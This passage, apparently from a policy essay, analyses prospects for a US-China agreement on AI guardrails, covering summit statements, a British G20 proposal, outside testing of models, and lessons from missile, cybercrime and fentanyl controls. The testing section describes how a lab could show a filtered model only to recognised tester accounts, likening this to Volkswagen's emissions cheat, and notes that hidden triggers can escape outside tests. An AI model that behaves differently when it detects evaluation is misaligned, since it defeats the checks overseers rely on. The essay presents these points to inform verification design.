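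A few days before the third meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the American side has publicly come to proposing a common test, though governments can share testing methods without agreeing on a pass mark. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

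Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention minimum guardrails or any new AI commitment. Trump's interview is therefore weak evidence that the two governments agreed on anything they would have to carry out.

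Britain and the United States have gone further in practice. In a 2024 memorandum, their AI institutes agreed to develop common testing methods and to run at least one joint test of a publicly available model. The joint assessment of Moonshot's K3 shows that two governments can agree on tests and publish the results within a week of a model's launch. But it only reports findings, and doesn't set a standard for Moonshot to meet or commit either government to act.

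The most ambitious proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes both China and the United States, in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office gives four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
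- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

The third aim could lead to a common test, and the fourth comes closest to addressing copied capabilities. None of the aims specifies a request that models must refuse, sets a rule for open weights or establishes a response to breaches. Burnham described agreement as an aim, so the announcement does not bind other countries. The firmest commitment is that UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

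Britain would also be asking other countries for something its own law does not yet require. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told APEC leaders in November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. He would therefore probably block a strong G20 declaration.

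### What testers can check from outside

States have often rejected arms agreements because they couldn't tell whether the other side was complying. Guardrails are easier to check in one respect, because a lab that wants customers has to let outsiders use its model.

| How the lab offers the model | What a foreign tester can do | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Run any test, with the refusals in place or removed | Behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off |
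| Public service | Send requests through ordinary accounts | Special treatment of accounts the lab recognises |
| Approved customers only | Nothing, unless the lab or its government grants access | Almost everything |
| Military or internal use | Nothing | Everything, including whether the model exists |

A lab could cheat on tests of a public service. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up a car's exhaust only while the test lasted. Similarly, a lab that identified the testers' accounts could apply its filters only to them. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary-looking accounts from several countries at unannounced times.

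Outside testing also favours the United States. American officials can download many of the best Chinese models, but Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese official who wanted to test it secretly would have to use the kind of false identity that the US government complains about. A fair agreement would have to give each government's testers lawful accounts.

American companies might fear that China would use those accounts to copy their models. A cap on requests would largely prevent this. A test with 30,000 requests is about 0.2 percent of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, and a well-guarded model would refuse most of the forbidden requests, leaving a copier with poor training data. It may be harder to persuade companies to admit testers before release, when changes are easiest. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report from September that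 Anthropic had declined to give UK AISI its latest model for testing before release, which suggests that a Chinese agency would have little chance of early access.

Outsiders can't test a model that an army or a lab keeps to itself. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre to estimate roughly how large a model its owner could train, but they couldn't learn from this which requests the model refuses. Spies and whistleblowers might reveal more, though a government could rarely publish such evidence without exposing its source.

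An agreement aimed at criminals and terrorists could exclude secret models, because these groups mostly use models they can download or rent. The governments would have to accept that each keeps unguarded models for its own use. They could still promise to protect the weights of those models from theft, but neither could easily check that the other had done so.

### Missiles, cybercrime and fentanyl

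Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, states police their own exporters. The G7 countries created the regime in 1987. Its members, now 35, share a list of missiles and parts, and each decides on export licences under its own laws. The strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties.

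The Missile Technology Control Regime has made missiles harder to build. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure, and states that continued had to rely on fewer and often worse suppliers. But North Korea, Iran and Pakistan all built long-range missiles, partly with help from outside the regime.

China never joined the regime, but bargaining with the United States helped lead it to adopt missile export controls of its own. In 1992 it promised to follow the regime's guidelines in exchange for relief from American sanctions. The United States imposed new sanctions in 1993 over missile technology sent to Pakistan, then lifted them in 1994 after China made a further promise. China published its export controls as domestic law in 2002, ten years after the first promise and after at least one apparent breach. An AI agreement that took as long would come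 too late, because many generations of models would already have been released.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, deals with criminals rather than exporters. About 80 states have joined. Each must criminalize certain acts, including supplying a program designed mainly for breaking into computers, and help the others investigate. Each also names a contact available at all hours. The American and Chinese statements on their incident channel don't mention such a contact. The convention has given many countries similar laws, but a 2014 review by its own committee found that requests for evidence usually took 6 to 24 months.

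China and Russia haven't joined the Budapest Convention. China signed a newer UN cybercrime convention at a ceremony in October 2025, but the United States did not sign it there. Both conventions would apply to a model that someone had stripped of its refusals and sold as a hacking tool, but they would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer can truthfully say that it was not designed mainly for crime.

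Fentanyl is the closest recent example of China enforcing rules for America's benefit. Chinese companies make chemicals that Mexican gangs turn into the drug. In late 2025, Trump halved a tariff linked to fentanyl after Xi promised to restrict the trade. By September 2026, Chinese and American police had together arrested dozens of suspects in cases involving synthetic drugs and their ingredients, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that China had also added export controls on two more of the chemicals. Beijing will therefore police its own companies when it gets something in return, even when most of the victims are American.

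All these arrangements depend on physical obstacles that software doesn't face. A drug gang needs a new shipment of chemicals for each batch, so stopping one shipment prevents some harm. A missile buyer needs special steel and engines. But someone with an ordinary gigabit connection can copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours. If everyone with a copy passed it on to one new person every three and a half hours, one copy would become more than 1,000 in about a day and a half.

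The missile regime also exempts software and technical information already in the public domain. That exemption does limited damage because anyone with a published drawing of a rocket engine still has to build the engine. An open-weight model's published file is itself the dangerous product, so the same exemption would leave little to control. The chips needed to run the largest models are a better match for missile technology because they are expensive, physical and made by few companies, but controlling them wouldn't limit who can run a small model on a laptop.

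### Shared danger and rivalry

The case for an agreement is that the United States and China are both targets. An attacker can use whichever capable model has the weakest guardrails, so guardrails on American models do little to protect American hospitals if an equally capable Chinese model has none. The same is true for Chinese hospitals if the model without guardrails is American.

Suppose that guardrails cost each country's labs 2 units in lost sales, and that attackers with an unguarded model from either country cost each country 5. Each country loses 2 if both require guardrails and 5 if neither does. A country that acts alone loses 7, because it pays for its guardrails and suffers the attacks anyway. Neither country would gain by cheating on an agreement, because its loss would rise from 2 to 5. Each only needs confidence that the other will comply, which outside testing can help provide.

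Rivalry changes the result by rewarding the country that cheats. If cheating also wins it customers worth 4 from its more cautious rival, its loss falls from 5 to 1, which is less than the 2 it loses by complying. Each country then does better by cheating whatever the other does, so the agreement would need penalties as well as confidence to hold. With these invented numbers, this happens when the advantage from cheating exceeds 3.

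American officials talk as if the advantage were enormous. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Later that month, Trump said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Equally suspicious Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July (Asia Times, 2026).

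Chen and Li report that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory on distillation further evidence of American "technological hegemony" and of a wish to monopolise computing power. The charge has some merit. A government concerned mainly with misuse would also have asked for guardrails, but none of the main American measures against copying would require a copied model to refuse any request. The US government also announced tighter chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

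But an American commercial motive doesn't make the test results wrong. K3 will help users develop exploits, which endangers Chinese companies too. The United States could answer the charge of monopoly by offering to apply the same tests and publication rules to American open-weight models, including Meta's. Nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li, and they might find a common safety rule more acceptable than a ban.

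How much a country gains by cheating also depends on which capability the agreement restricts. A model that helps find software flaws attracts paying customers, so a country that restricted this skill could lose a lot of business if other countries didn't. Far fewer customers would leave because a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious. A first agreement would therefore have a better chance if it covered only biological weapons and required advance notice and testing before a lab publishes the weights of a model that might help make them.
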